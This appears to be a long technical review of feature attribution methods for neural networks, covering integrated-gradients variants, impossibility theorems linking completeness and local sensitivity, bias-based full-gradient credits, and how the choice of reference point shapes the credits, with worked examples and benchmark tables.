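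The 2026 version averages integrated gradients over many references spread evenly along the line, which is equivalent to using the weight w(α) = α. Its main result is that this cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third. But the credits also shrink. In a linear model they fall by half while the standard deviation of the noise falls by only 42%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the credit. The weight also grows towards the input, where a saturated network is flat. For f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), x receives a credit of 0.19 instead of 0.993, and most of the original saturation error returns. The experiments used three simple functions of three variables, so they provide little evidence about trained networks.

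*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) builds on IDGI. Its method, ERIG, also divides each change in output among the features, but sets the shares with a softmax of the squared gradients. A setting τ controls how evenly the credit spreads. Where all the gradients are small, the shares are nearly equal, so random spikes on the plateau have little effect.

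ERIG's reported gains over the next-best method average about 24% in how well the heatmap matches the object, with a 47-fold gain in stability when the image changes slightly. On tests that restore or remove pixels in order of credit, its average lead was only 0.44%. On ResNet-101, for example, ERIG scored 0.489 for restoring pixels, IDGI 0.492 and integrated gradients 0.395. The comparison gives IDGI independent support on this test but shows little further improvement in ranking pixels. The gain in stability is also partly built in, because giving every pixel equal credit would be extremely stable but explain nothing.

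The shares in ERIG add up to 1, so the method is complete. But a softmax never returns exactly zero, so features with no influence also receive credit, which violates Sensitivity(b). If an unconnected third input is added to the two-input network, the credits at (1, 1, 1) with the recommended τ = 3 are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.

The methods differ sharply on the earlier example, F = min(5x₁, 1) + 2x₂ − 2x₃, where the output changes by 1:

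| Method | Credits to x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Total | Guarantees given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1, 2, −2 | 1 | none |
| Left IG, 90% | 0.9, 0.36, −0.36 | 0.9 | completeness, linearity |
| IDG | 5, 2, −2 | 5 | completeness, linearity |
| IDGI | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 | 1 | linearity |
| Path-sampled, evenly spread | 0.1, 1, −1 | 0.1 | completeness |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 1 | linearity, Sensitivity(b) |

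All the repairs keep implementation invariance, because they rely only on the function's outputs and gradients. IDG, IDGI and ERIG, the three that weight by the change in output, rank x₁ first, as does Left IG. That ranking is a reasonable account of what made the output rise along this particular line, but it is wrong about which single input the prediction depends on most, since removing either x₂ or x₃ would change the output by 2 and removing x₁ would change it by only 1.

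### Changing the path instead

Some researchers curve the path instead of weighting it. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG² follows steeper gradients to avoid saturated regions, while Guided IG first moves the features with small gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses a similar idea to find the components of a language model that carry out a task. A curved path keeps completeness because the fundamental theorem holds for any path. But if the path depends on the network, linearity fails, because the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either one.

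Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, raise the concern that integrated gradients counts points near the reference as much as the input itself, so a bump in the function far from the input can affect the credits merely by lying on the line between the two. In one test, they moved a bump around a circle, keeping it far from the input, and integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the line. IDG can make this worse because it weights gradients by the change in output. Walker and colleagues show an image whose most informative gradient comes at α = 0.02, when the picture is almost black.

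Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the line with a cloud of noisy images. The clouds are broad at the start of the line and get narrower towards the input. On 1,000 ImageNet images and two classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report, and its lead was clearest on those that take the sign of the credit into account. Its credits add up to the change in the network's average output over the noisy images, so they do not exactly account for the prediction on the original image.

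## Why local sensitivity and complete accounting conflict

LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients each fix some failures and leave or create others. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because an attribution with only one number per input feature can't in general both describe how the network behaves near the input and account for the whole output.

One proposal is to credit the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. The credits then add up to the output, but where the output is flat, they don't show which input was responsible. A later theorem shows that complete attributions may reveal nothing about how the network responds to small changes in its input.

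### The two requirements

In each region of a piecewise-linear network, the output is F(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret say that an attribution has *weak dependence* if it stays the same throughout a region and depends only on that region's w and b. The gradient meets this requirement because it equals w, and Guided Backpropagation also meets it. The requirement is weak because two separate regions with the same w and b may receive different attributions.

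Their definition of completeness is looser than the one used so far. An attribution S is complete if some formula φ recovers the output from the attribution and the input:

φ(S(x), x) = F(x) for every network and every input

A second version of completeness requires that F(x) − F(x′) can be recovered from the attributions at the input and the reference, but not necessarily by summing them. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is complete in this sense because multiplying it by the input gives the output.

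If the credits themselves must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the conflict is immediate. Weak dependence keeps the credits and their sum constant throughout a region, but the output changes if F has a nonzero slope there. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the conflict remains under the looser definition, which lets the reader combine the credits with the input values.

### Counting parameters

With D inputs, the linear function in a region has D weights and one constant, but an attribution has only D numbers. Under weak dependence, the attribution must compress these D + 1 numbers into D, so according to the proof, two different linear functions must share the same attribution.

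For example, 3x − 2 and 3x + 5 both have a gradient of 3. Given this gradient and the same x, φ must return the same value for both functions, so that value is wrong for at least one of them. The same argument applies to any attribution that two different linear functions share, because they can't be equal throughout a region.

Using a reference does not help in general, because the region containing the input and the region containing the reference may have different constants. The paper's supplement lists two exceptions. A network without biases has no constants to recover, and the constant cancels if the input and the reference lie in the same region.

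The proof also needs an assumption that is missing from the supplement. Linear functions have D + 1 parameters and attributions have D values, but this difference alone does not force two functions to share an attribution, because a single number can encode two. For example, alternating the digits of w = 0.25 and b = 0.71 gives 0.2751, from which both can be recovered. An attribution that used this code would satisfy both definitions. If the attribution varies continuously with w and b, two functions must share one, because no continuous function can map D + 1 dimensions into D without giving two points the same value.

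This gap matters little in practice. A heatmap that encoded weights in alternating digits would be unreadable. The conflict with ordinary completeness, where the credits themselves must add up, also does not depend on continuity.

### What a flat region leaves out

On a plateau, the conflict does not depend on continuity either. Consider two networks:

P(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1)

Q(x₁, x₂) = min(x₂, 1)

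Wherever both inputs are above 1, both networks return 1, with weights of 0 and a constant of 1. If we divide the input space at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 for both networks, weak dependence gives them the same attribution at (2, 2). But only x₁ raised the output of P from its value at (0, 0), and only x₂ raised the output of Q. A complete method that satisfies Sensitivity(b) must therefore give x₁ and x₂ credits of 1 and 0 for P, and 0 and 1 for Q.

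The flat region has the same weights and constant in both networks, so these can't show which input produced the output. To credit an input whose effect has saturated, a method therefore needs information from outside the region. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients get this information by comparing the input with a reference.

### The same slope but a different ranking

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost of this comparison with a function of two inputs. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients ranks the inputs differently at three points in the upper region:

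| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 |

At (4, 4), the gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3 along the first quarter of the line, and 3 and 1 along the rest. The average gradients are therefore 2.5 and 1.5, and multiplying them by 4 gives 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5), two-thirds of the line lies in the lower region, where x₂ has the larger gradient, so x₂ receives more credit.

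The function is an awkward choice because it is discontinuous. At (1, 0.5) it equals 2.5, but it drops to 0 if x₁ rises slightly. No ReLU network can jump like this, and the jumps also break the completeness of integrated gradients. At (4, 2) the credits of 7 and 2.5 add up to 9.5, but the output is 14.

A continuous network gives the same numbers at all three points:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1)

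When both inputs are at most 1, both ReLUs are off and F = x₁ + 3x₂. When both are above 1, the constants cancel and F = 3x₁ + x₂. The diagonal from (0, 0) passes through only these two regions, so integrated gradients gives the same credits as before. The discontinuity therefore does not cause the change in ranking.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same credits. At (4, 4), the input to each ReLU rises from −1 to 3 and its output rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is ¾. The credit is 4 · (1 + 2 · ¾) = 10 for x₁ and 4 · (3 − 2 · ¾) = 6 for x₂. At (2, 2), the multiplier is ½ and the credits are 4 and 4. At (1.5, 1.5), the multiplier is ⅓ and the credits are 2.5 and 3.5.

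The methods agree because this network is a sum of one function of x₁ and another of x₂. Linearity and Sensitivity(b) require that each input get the credit for its own function, and completeness sets the amount equal to that function's change from the reference. The Shapley value satisfies all three, so it gives the same result. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

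Srinivas and Fleuret call the credits at (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at all three points. But at (1.5, 1.5), setting x₂ to 0 in the continuous network lowers the output by 3.5, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by only 2.5. The credits are correct as shares of the output, and they mislead only a reader who uses them to decide which input to change slightly.

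The example also does not show that the conflict is unavoidable. Gradient × input adds up to the output at all three points and always ranks x₁ first, because the constant in the upper region happens to be zero. It does not add up to the output where x₁ is above 1 and x₂ is below 1. The continuous network computes 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 there, so at (2, 0.5) the attributions are 6 and 1.5, which sum to 7.5, while the output is 5.5. The difference comes from the constant −2, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

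### Giving credit to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to report more than D numbers. Their *full-gradient* representation consists of the gradient for each input and a credit for each bias. In a ReLU network,

F(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂F/∂bₖ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. To derive this, they treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the products of its inputs and gradients add up exactly to the output. Within a linear region, the gradients and the bias credits are both constant. The representation therefore satisfies weak dependence, and together with the input values it recovers the output.

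For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the parts are:

| x | Output | x times its gradient | Outer bias | Inner bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Srinivas and Fleuret see it as an advantage that these credits do not depend on a reference, but the credits at x = 2 leave out the role of x.

Comparing the rows for x = 0 and x = 2 helps a little. Only the inner bias's credit changes, from −1 to 0, which shows that the ReLU switched off. But this comparison needs a reference, which the method was meant to avoid, and it identifies a unit rather than an input.

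The loss is more serious with several inputs. In the two-input network at (1, 1), full-gradients gives 0 to both inputs, 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner bias. The input credits therefore provide no more information than the gradient about which inputs were responsible. Full-gradients satisfies both formal requirements, but it does not solve the saturation problem that motivated DeepLIFT.

The bias credits also depend on the implementation. The same function can be written as x − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the only bias in this version, the −1 inside the ReLU, gets a credit of 1. The biases in the other version get the same total credit, but it goes to a constant outside the ReLU.

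For networks with other nonlinear functions, Srinivas and Fleuret define an *implicit bias* as the function's output minus its slope times its input. A sigmoid with an input of 5 returns 0.993, while its slope times its input is only 0.033, so the implicit bias is 0.960. Including this term makes the total correct by definition, but it also receives nearly all the credit for a saturated unit. The running averages in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, also count as implicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases in practical networks are often much larger than the explicit ones, so leaving them out could omit a large part of the output.

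### FullGrad heatmaps

A list of credits for thousands of biases is hard to read, but in a convolutional network each filter applies the same bias at every position, so the credits for that bias form a map that can be laid over the image. Srinivas and Fleuret's *FullGrad* method takes the absolute values of the gradient × input map and each bias map, rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the maps.

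The FullGrad heatmap loses the guarantees of the full representation. Taking absolute values removes the signs, rescaling changes the total, and the biases in fully connected layers have no position on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret stress that the heatmap is only approximate and, like any other saliency map, can't satisfy both requirements.

FullGrad still did well in their tests on natural images. In one, they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest and measured how much a VGG-16 classifier's output changed. The output changed least with FullGrad, which suggests that it was best at finding unimportant pixels. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because blacking out the highest-ranked ones created artificial edges, and several methods then did no better than random removal. In the other test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100 images and trained a new classifier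 on the result. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad ranked the pixels.

On handwritten digits, the ranking depended on the test and on how they processed the maps:

| Method | Turning an 8 into a 3, higher is better | Removing low-ranked pixels, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.63 |

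The first test requires signed credits because it measures the change in log-odds after removing pixels that favour an 8 over a 3. The second column gives the fractional change in output at the highest removal level tested. Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from last place to first in one test and made it worse in the other. The standard deviations in the first test were about 18 to 21 for these four methods, so its differences are weak evidence.

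Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that integrated gradients did well in the pixel-removal test because digit images are nearly black and white and the test replaced pixels with black. A reviewer of their paper had asked them to show how the processing affected the results. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing according to the measure that matters most for the application. This is sensible, but it means that a good FullGrad score reflects the processing as much as the credits for the biases.

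### What complete credits can hide

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024, preprint 2022) that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's local behaviour. Their examples of such methods are integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

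With a single input, completeness alone is enough to show why. Three functions that rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2 can behave quite differently near x = 2:

| Function | Complete credit at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x/2 | 1 | ½ | 1.05 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Suppose someone sees only the credit of 1 and must say whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. If they answer "raise" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the second function and 1 − p for the third. Averaged over the two functions, they are right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. The first function also gives a credit of 1, but it is on a plateau, so a small increase in x would leave the output unchanged.

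Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs. We can add to any network F a function d(x₁) that is 0 at both the reference and the actual input but has a steep slope at the latter. A few ReLUs are enough to build d. Under integrated gradients, x₁ gets a credit of 0 for d because d's total change is 0, and the other inputs get 0 because d does not depend on them. By linearity, F + d has the same credits as F, but its slope with respect to x₁ at the actual input can be anything, depending on d.

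Giving up linearity would not avoid the problem. IDGI and ERIG, described in the previous section, are complete but not linear. These methods and DeepLIFT must also give the single input a credit of 1 for each of the three functions in the table.

Completeness and linearity are compatible, and the theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the credits of a method that has both. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, a description that fits Srinivas and Fleuret's result better.

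Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, identifying spurious features, and *algorithmic recourse* (finding changes that would produce a better decision for the person affected). Someone refused a loan might see a large positive attribution for income and conclude that earning slightly more would help. If the model behaved like min(x, 1) or min(2x, 3 − x), that conclusion would be wrong.

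Complete attributions can still be true under the theorem. In all three functions, x raised the output by 1 from the reference. The theorem describes what can happen in the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions for trained networks are misleading in this way. But saturation is a common condition in which a large credit and a zero slope occur together, so the problem can arise in practice.

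Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient can describe local behaviour where SHAP and integrated gradients may fail. More broadly, they recommend defining the task first, then carrying it out by running the model repeatedly, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. For the two-input network, four runs, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), show that either input is enough and that adding the second changes nothing. Testing every combination is impossible with thousands of features, so this approach works only when the user has a specific question.

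### Later results

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

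This is compatible with the success of gradients in Bilodeau and colleagues' work. A gradient gives the slope at one point, which may be enough to predict the effect of a small change, but very different functions can have the same slope there. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative and discuss how to modify the methods to meet them. Their result therefore supports stating one's assumptions about the model rather than abandoning explanations.

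Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit: no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others. For a collinear pair, the ranking amounts to a coin flip. "Complete" can't mean here that the credits add up to the output, because a ranking has no amounts to add. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This may make rankings more stable, but a complete credit still would not show whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the input.

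## How the choice of reference point decides the credit

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can credit a saturated input because they compare it with a reference, which the user has to choose. Any reference determines which features can receive credit, and a poor one can bring back the zero attributions that both methods were meant to remove.

### A reference inside the flat region

In the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1, a complete method must give x the whole difference between f(2) and the output at the reference:

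| Reference | Output at the reference | Credit to x at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

With a reference of 1.5 and an input of 2, the slope is zero everywhere between the two, so integrated gradients averages only zeros. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule compares two runs in which the ReLU is off, so its multiplier is also zero. Both methods are working correctly, because the output is the same at 1.5 and 2. But someone who wants to know whether x produced the output learns no more than they would from the gradient.

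The same thing happens with two inputs when either is enough to bring the output to 1. At (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives each input a credit of ½, and a reference of (0.25, 0.25) gives each ¼. A reference of (0.5, 0.5) gives neither input any credit, because the output has already reached 1 there. This could easily happen with photographs. In the brightness tests on Inception, the output for most images had levelled off by 20% of full brightness, so using a half-brightness copy of the image as the reference would leave little change in output to credit to the pixels.

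Running the network on the reference is a simple check. If the network gives the same output for the reference as for the input, the credits will add up to zero, although individual credits can still be non-zero if they cancel.

### References built into other methods

Gradient × input also has a reference, which is fixed at zero because the method estimates the effect of setting the input to zero. Zero lies outside the flat region in both toy networks, but this doesn't help because the method takes the slope only at the input itself.

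The meaning of zero depends on how the researcher prepared the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* illustrates this with the Lorenz-63 system. In the system's original coordinates, zero is a state the system never visits. If the researcher subtracts each variable's mean, zero becomes the average state, and the credits explain departures from it.

LRP's rules contain more complicated references. *Deep Taylor Decomposition*, a theory that Montavon and colleagues proposed to justify several of these rules, chooses a *root point* for each unit, which is a set of input values at which the unit's output is zero. The theory then credits each input with its weight multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point. Because each unit has its own root point, the method does not compare the whole prediction with a single reference input.

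Many root points are usually available. The unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), used earlier to illustrate LRP, has an output of 3 at (2, 1). Its output falls to zero wherever x₂ = 2x₁, and different rules choose different points on that line:

| Rule | Root point | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| z⁺-rule | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
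| w²-rule, which takes the nearest root point | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Each pair of credits adds up to 3. The z⁺-rule's root point keeps x₂ at its actual value, so x₂ gets no credit. Under the w²-rule, x₂ gets positive credit despite its negative weight, because its actual value of 1 is below its root-point value of 1.6.

The choice of rule also matters in trained networks. In the Lorenz-63 experiments, credits from the ε- and γ-rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. Using the z⁺-rule in just one layer lowered the correlation to 0.68.

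### Whether the theory justifies the root points

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) concluded that the theory cannot support the explanations based on it. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within one linear region, so a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge the area where root points may lie.

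Sixt and Landgraf show that if the root points stay fixed within each linear region, the whole decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. In a flat region the gradient is zero, so no valid choice of fixed root points can restore the missing credit. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can deal with saturation because they use distant references, which the theory excludes.

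If the root points instead move as the input changes, the credits also depend on how the root points move. The theory doesn't limit this movement, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that one could therefore justify any explanation by choosing suitable root points.

They also tested whether the usual rules choose valid root points. Their network had ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLUs, with random, untrained weights. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. All four rules produced some root points with a different gradient, so those points must lie in another linear region. Under one rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In a separate check, they found that 13.85% of that rule's root points left the network's output unchanged, so those points could not explain the output.

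A tiny, untrained network was enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, but it does not show how much the violations affect heatmaps in practice. An LRP rule could still perform well in experiments, but its users would have to rely on those experiments because the theory does not single out any rule as correct.

### The same images with a different zero

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested saliency methods on two networks that behave identically but receive their images in different encodings. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds, with black pixels encoded as 0 and white pixels as 1.

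They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. The second network kept all the weights of the first. To cancel the shift m, they changed only the biases in the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly and had the same output and gradient for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should therefore be the same too, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

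Raw gradients passed the test, as did Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, which estimates the input patterns that activate a network's units. Gradient × input failed. A white pixel's value changes from 1 in the first encoding to 0 in the second, so its credit changes from its gradient to zero. A black pixel's value changes from 0 to −1, so its credit changes from zero to minus its gradient. The credit moves from the digit to the background, although the prediction is the same.

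Integrated gradients failed for the same reason when the reference was all zeros, since zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. It passed when every pixel in the reference was set to the lowest value in each dataset, which is black in both encodings.

Kindermans and colleagues then found a change that makes this reference fail too. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of subtracting 1 everywhere, and again adjusted the biases to cancel the pattern.

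| Method | After subtracting 1 | After adding a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | unchanged | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, root point of zero, as in LRP | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, root points learned from the data | unchanged | unchanged |

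The checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of all the methods that changed. In the new encoding, a black image contains the checkerboard, so a uniformly black reference no longer corresponds to a black image. PatternAttribution passed because it uses the covariance of the data to set its root points, and a constant pattern does not affect that covariance.

However, these failures occur only if the reference stays the same while the data change. If the user adds the checkerboard to the reference too, every difference from the reference is the same as before, and so is every hidden unit's value. Integrated gradients then gives both networks the same credits, and so would DeepLIFT. The experiment is good evidence against fixed recipes such as "use zeros", but not against references in general. To adjust the reference, though, the user must know how the data were encoded. Someone given only the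 second network might well choose a uniform image as the neutral reference.

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which would remove a constant shift, but they warn that this would not make attributions reliable under every transformation. A method can also pass their test without being good. Raw gradients, for example, pass it but still give no credit in a flat region.

### Pixels that match the reference

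Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scale a feature's credit by its difference from the reference, so a pixel with the same value in the input and the reference gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. For example, if the reference is black, black pixels never get credit.

A black reference gives black pixels no credit, even when the network is detecting darkness. Suppose a network detects a dark spot by computing F = 1 − x for a single pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. F is 1 for both a black pixel and the black reference, so the pixel gets no credit. With a white reference, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the pixel gets a credit of 1. But white pixels would then get no credit in a network that detects bright spots.

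*A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows this effect in photographs classified by VGG-19. With a white reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients highlighted the black background behind a white dog more than the dog. With a black reference, they highlighted the white background around green apples. These are selected examples, and the paper does not measure how often the problem occurs.

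Pixels that match the reference get no credit, and averaging the results for a black and a white reference does not always solve this. In a linear model, the average equals the result for a mid-grey reference, so mid-grey pixels would get no credit instead.

Zhang and colleagues propose assigning credit to the network's last convolutional feature maps rather than to pixels. These feature maps respond to larger patterns. Their heatmaps looked similar with black, white and random references. They also tested how accurately VGG-19 classified images as they restored the highest-ranked pixels to a black background. Their method scored 0.591, compared with 0.218 for integrated gradients and 0.167 for DeepLIFT. But Grad-CAM, which also uses feature maps and needs no reference, scored 0.534, so most of the improvement probably came from using feature maps.

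### Neutral inputs and shuffled DNA

The most common reference point is a neutral input, which is supposed to contain no evidence. The credits then measure what the input's features add to a reference without signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend an image for which the network gives every class a score near zero. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for handwritten digits but preferred a blurred copy of the image for small colour photographs. With a blurred reference, the credits measure what the detail removed by blurring contributes.

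A reference input that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral for the network. If it is unlike anything in the training data, the network's output for it may be meaningless. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that even an average state of the atmosphere may never occur. Integrated gradients also runs the network on points between the reference and the input, which can be unrealistic even when both of those are realistic. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule avoids this second problem because it runs the network only on the input and the reference.

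DNA has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Networks usually receive each position in a sequence as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. All zeros would mean a position with no letter, which no real sequence contains. Shrikumar and colleagues reported sensible results both when the reference was the typical frequencies of the four letters at every position and when they used several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averaged the credits.

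Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up the patterns they form, so the credits reflect what the order of the letters adds to the output. This works well for a network that detects short patterns. But if the network responds mainly to the proportion of G and C, the shuffled copies will have almost the same output as the original. The credits will then add up to about zero, even though that proportion produced the prediction.

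Shuffling also puts some letters back where they were. If 40% of a sequence is G, a position with a G has a G again in about 40% of the shuffled copies and gets no credit from those copies. Using more copies makes the average more stable, but common letters still tend to lose more credit than rare ones.

### An input from the opposite class

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain the predictions of networks that detect cancer in microscope slides in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*. They cut each slide into patches, and a pretrained network converts each patch into a list of features. For a slide with a tumour, they build the reference from random patches of 30 tumour-free slides. The credits therefore reflect what distinguishes the slide from tumour-free tissue.

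They considered and rejected several other references. A list of zeros may lie outside the data and have an unintended meaning to the classifier. The average over the dataset tends to favour the most common class. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, which recreates the saturation problem because there is little change to explain when the network already classifies the reference as a tumour.

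Vu and colleagues also changed what the credits measure. Their method, CIG, replaces the class score with the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the reference. They tested it by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with patches from the slide, in order of credit. A higher score on this test means the classifier reached the correct label sooner.

| Slides and classifier | Gradient | Integrated gradients | IDG | CIG |
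|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.950 |
| Breast cancer, simpler network | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma, CLAM | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.603 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, simpler network | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.281 |

CIG did best in three of these four comparisons, although the scores varied widely between slides. However, integrated gradients, IDG and CIG all used the same reference, so the table does not test whether the opposite class is a better reference than zeros. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, did as well as integrated gradients. The test also starts with patches from the opposite class, which may favor methods that use such patches as their reference.

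Squaring the distance discards the direction of the change. If a single feature lowers the only logit by 3, integrated gradients gives it −3, but CIG gives it +9. A high CIG credit therefore means that a feature moved the prediction away from the reference, whether or not it was evidence of a tumour.

A reference from the opposite class has other limits. With three types of kidney cancer, each type has two opposite classes, and the choice between them may change the explanation. Features that have the same values in the slide and the reference get no credit, even if the network cannot recognise a tumour without them. The reference patches are random, so each slide patch is paired with an unrelated one, and the features halfway between the two may not correspond to any real tissue.

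### An average over the data

*Expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over many references, usually drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) states that this makes the result less dependent on any one reference and more stable in practice. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the references, so they explain why the prediction is higher or lower than that average.

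Averaging the credits from several references can give a different result from using the average input as the reference. Suppose the references for f at x = 2 are 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which is in the flat region and gives x a credit of 0. Used separately, the references give credits of 1 and 0, which average to ½. Each separate reference is also a real example, whereas the average of many photographs looks like none of them. A black pixel can also get credit from every reference in which that pixel is not black.

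But averaging can bring back part of the saturation problem. If 90% of the data lie on the plateau of f and the other 10% lie at x = 0, then x receives a credit of only 0.1. This correctly measures how far the output is above the average of 0.9, but a reader could conclude that x hardly matters, when it produced the entire output. The problem is greatest when the predicted class is common. It is smaller with a thousand equally common classes, because 99.9% of the references will come from other classes and few are likely to share the input's plateau.

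Integrated gradients still computes gradients at points between each reference and the input, and averaging over references does not make those points more realistic.

### A reference defined by the prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek choose a reference by specifying the prediction it should produce. Their method, FRInGe, looks for an image for which the network gives every class the same probability. The credits then explain the change from these equal probabilities to the network's actual prediction.

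FRInGe starts from the original image and changes it in small steps. A sequence of target predictions guides these steps. The targets are spaced along the shortest path between the actual prediction and the uniform one under the Fisher–Rao distance, which treats the square roots of the probabilities as points on a sphere. FRInGe limits the size of each step and favours smooth changes to the image. It then adds up the gradients of the predicted class's logit along the resulting path of images.

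Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. One measure, MAS insertion, tests whether the network's confidence rises in line with the share of credit restored to the image. FRInGe had the highest average on this measure for five of the six classifiers. Ordinary insertion and deletion scores depend only on how a method ranks the pixels, and on these it did less well:

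| Measure and classifier | Integrated gradients | BlurIG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS insertion, ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| MAS insertion, Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
| Insertion, ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| Insertion, Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| Deletion, ResNet-18 (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| Deletion, Inception-v3 (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.240 |

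BlurIG gradually blurs the image instead of fading it to black. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may have had an advantage because the tests also blurred pixels. FRInGe did better than integrated gradients in all six rows, but it changes both the reference and the path, so we can't tell from the scores which change helped.

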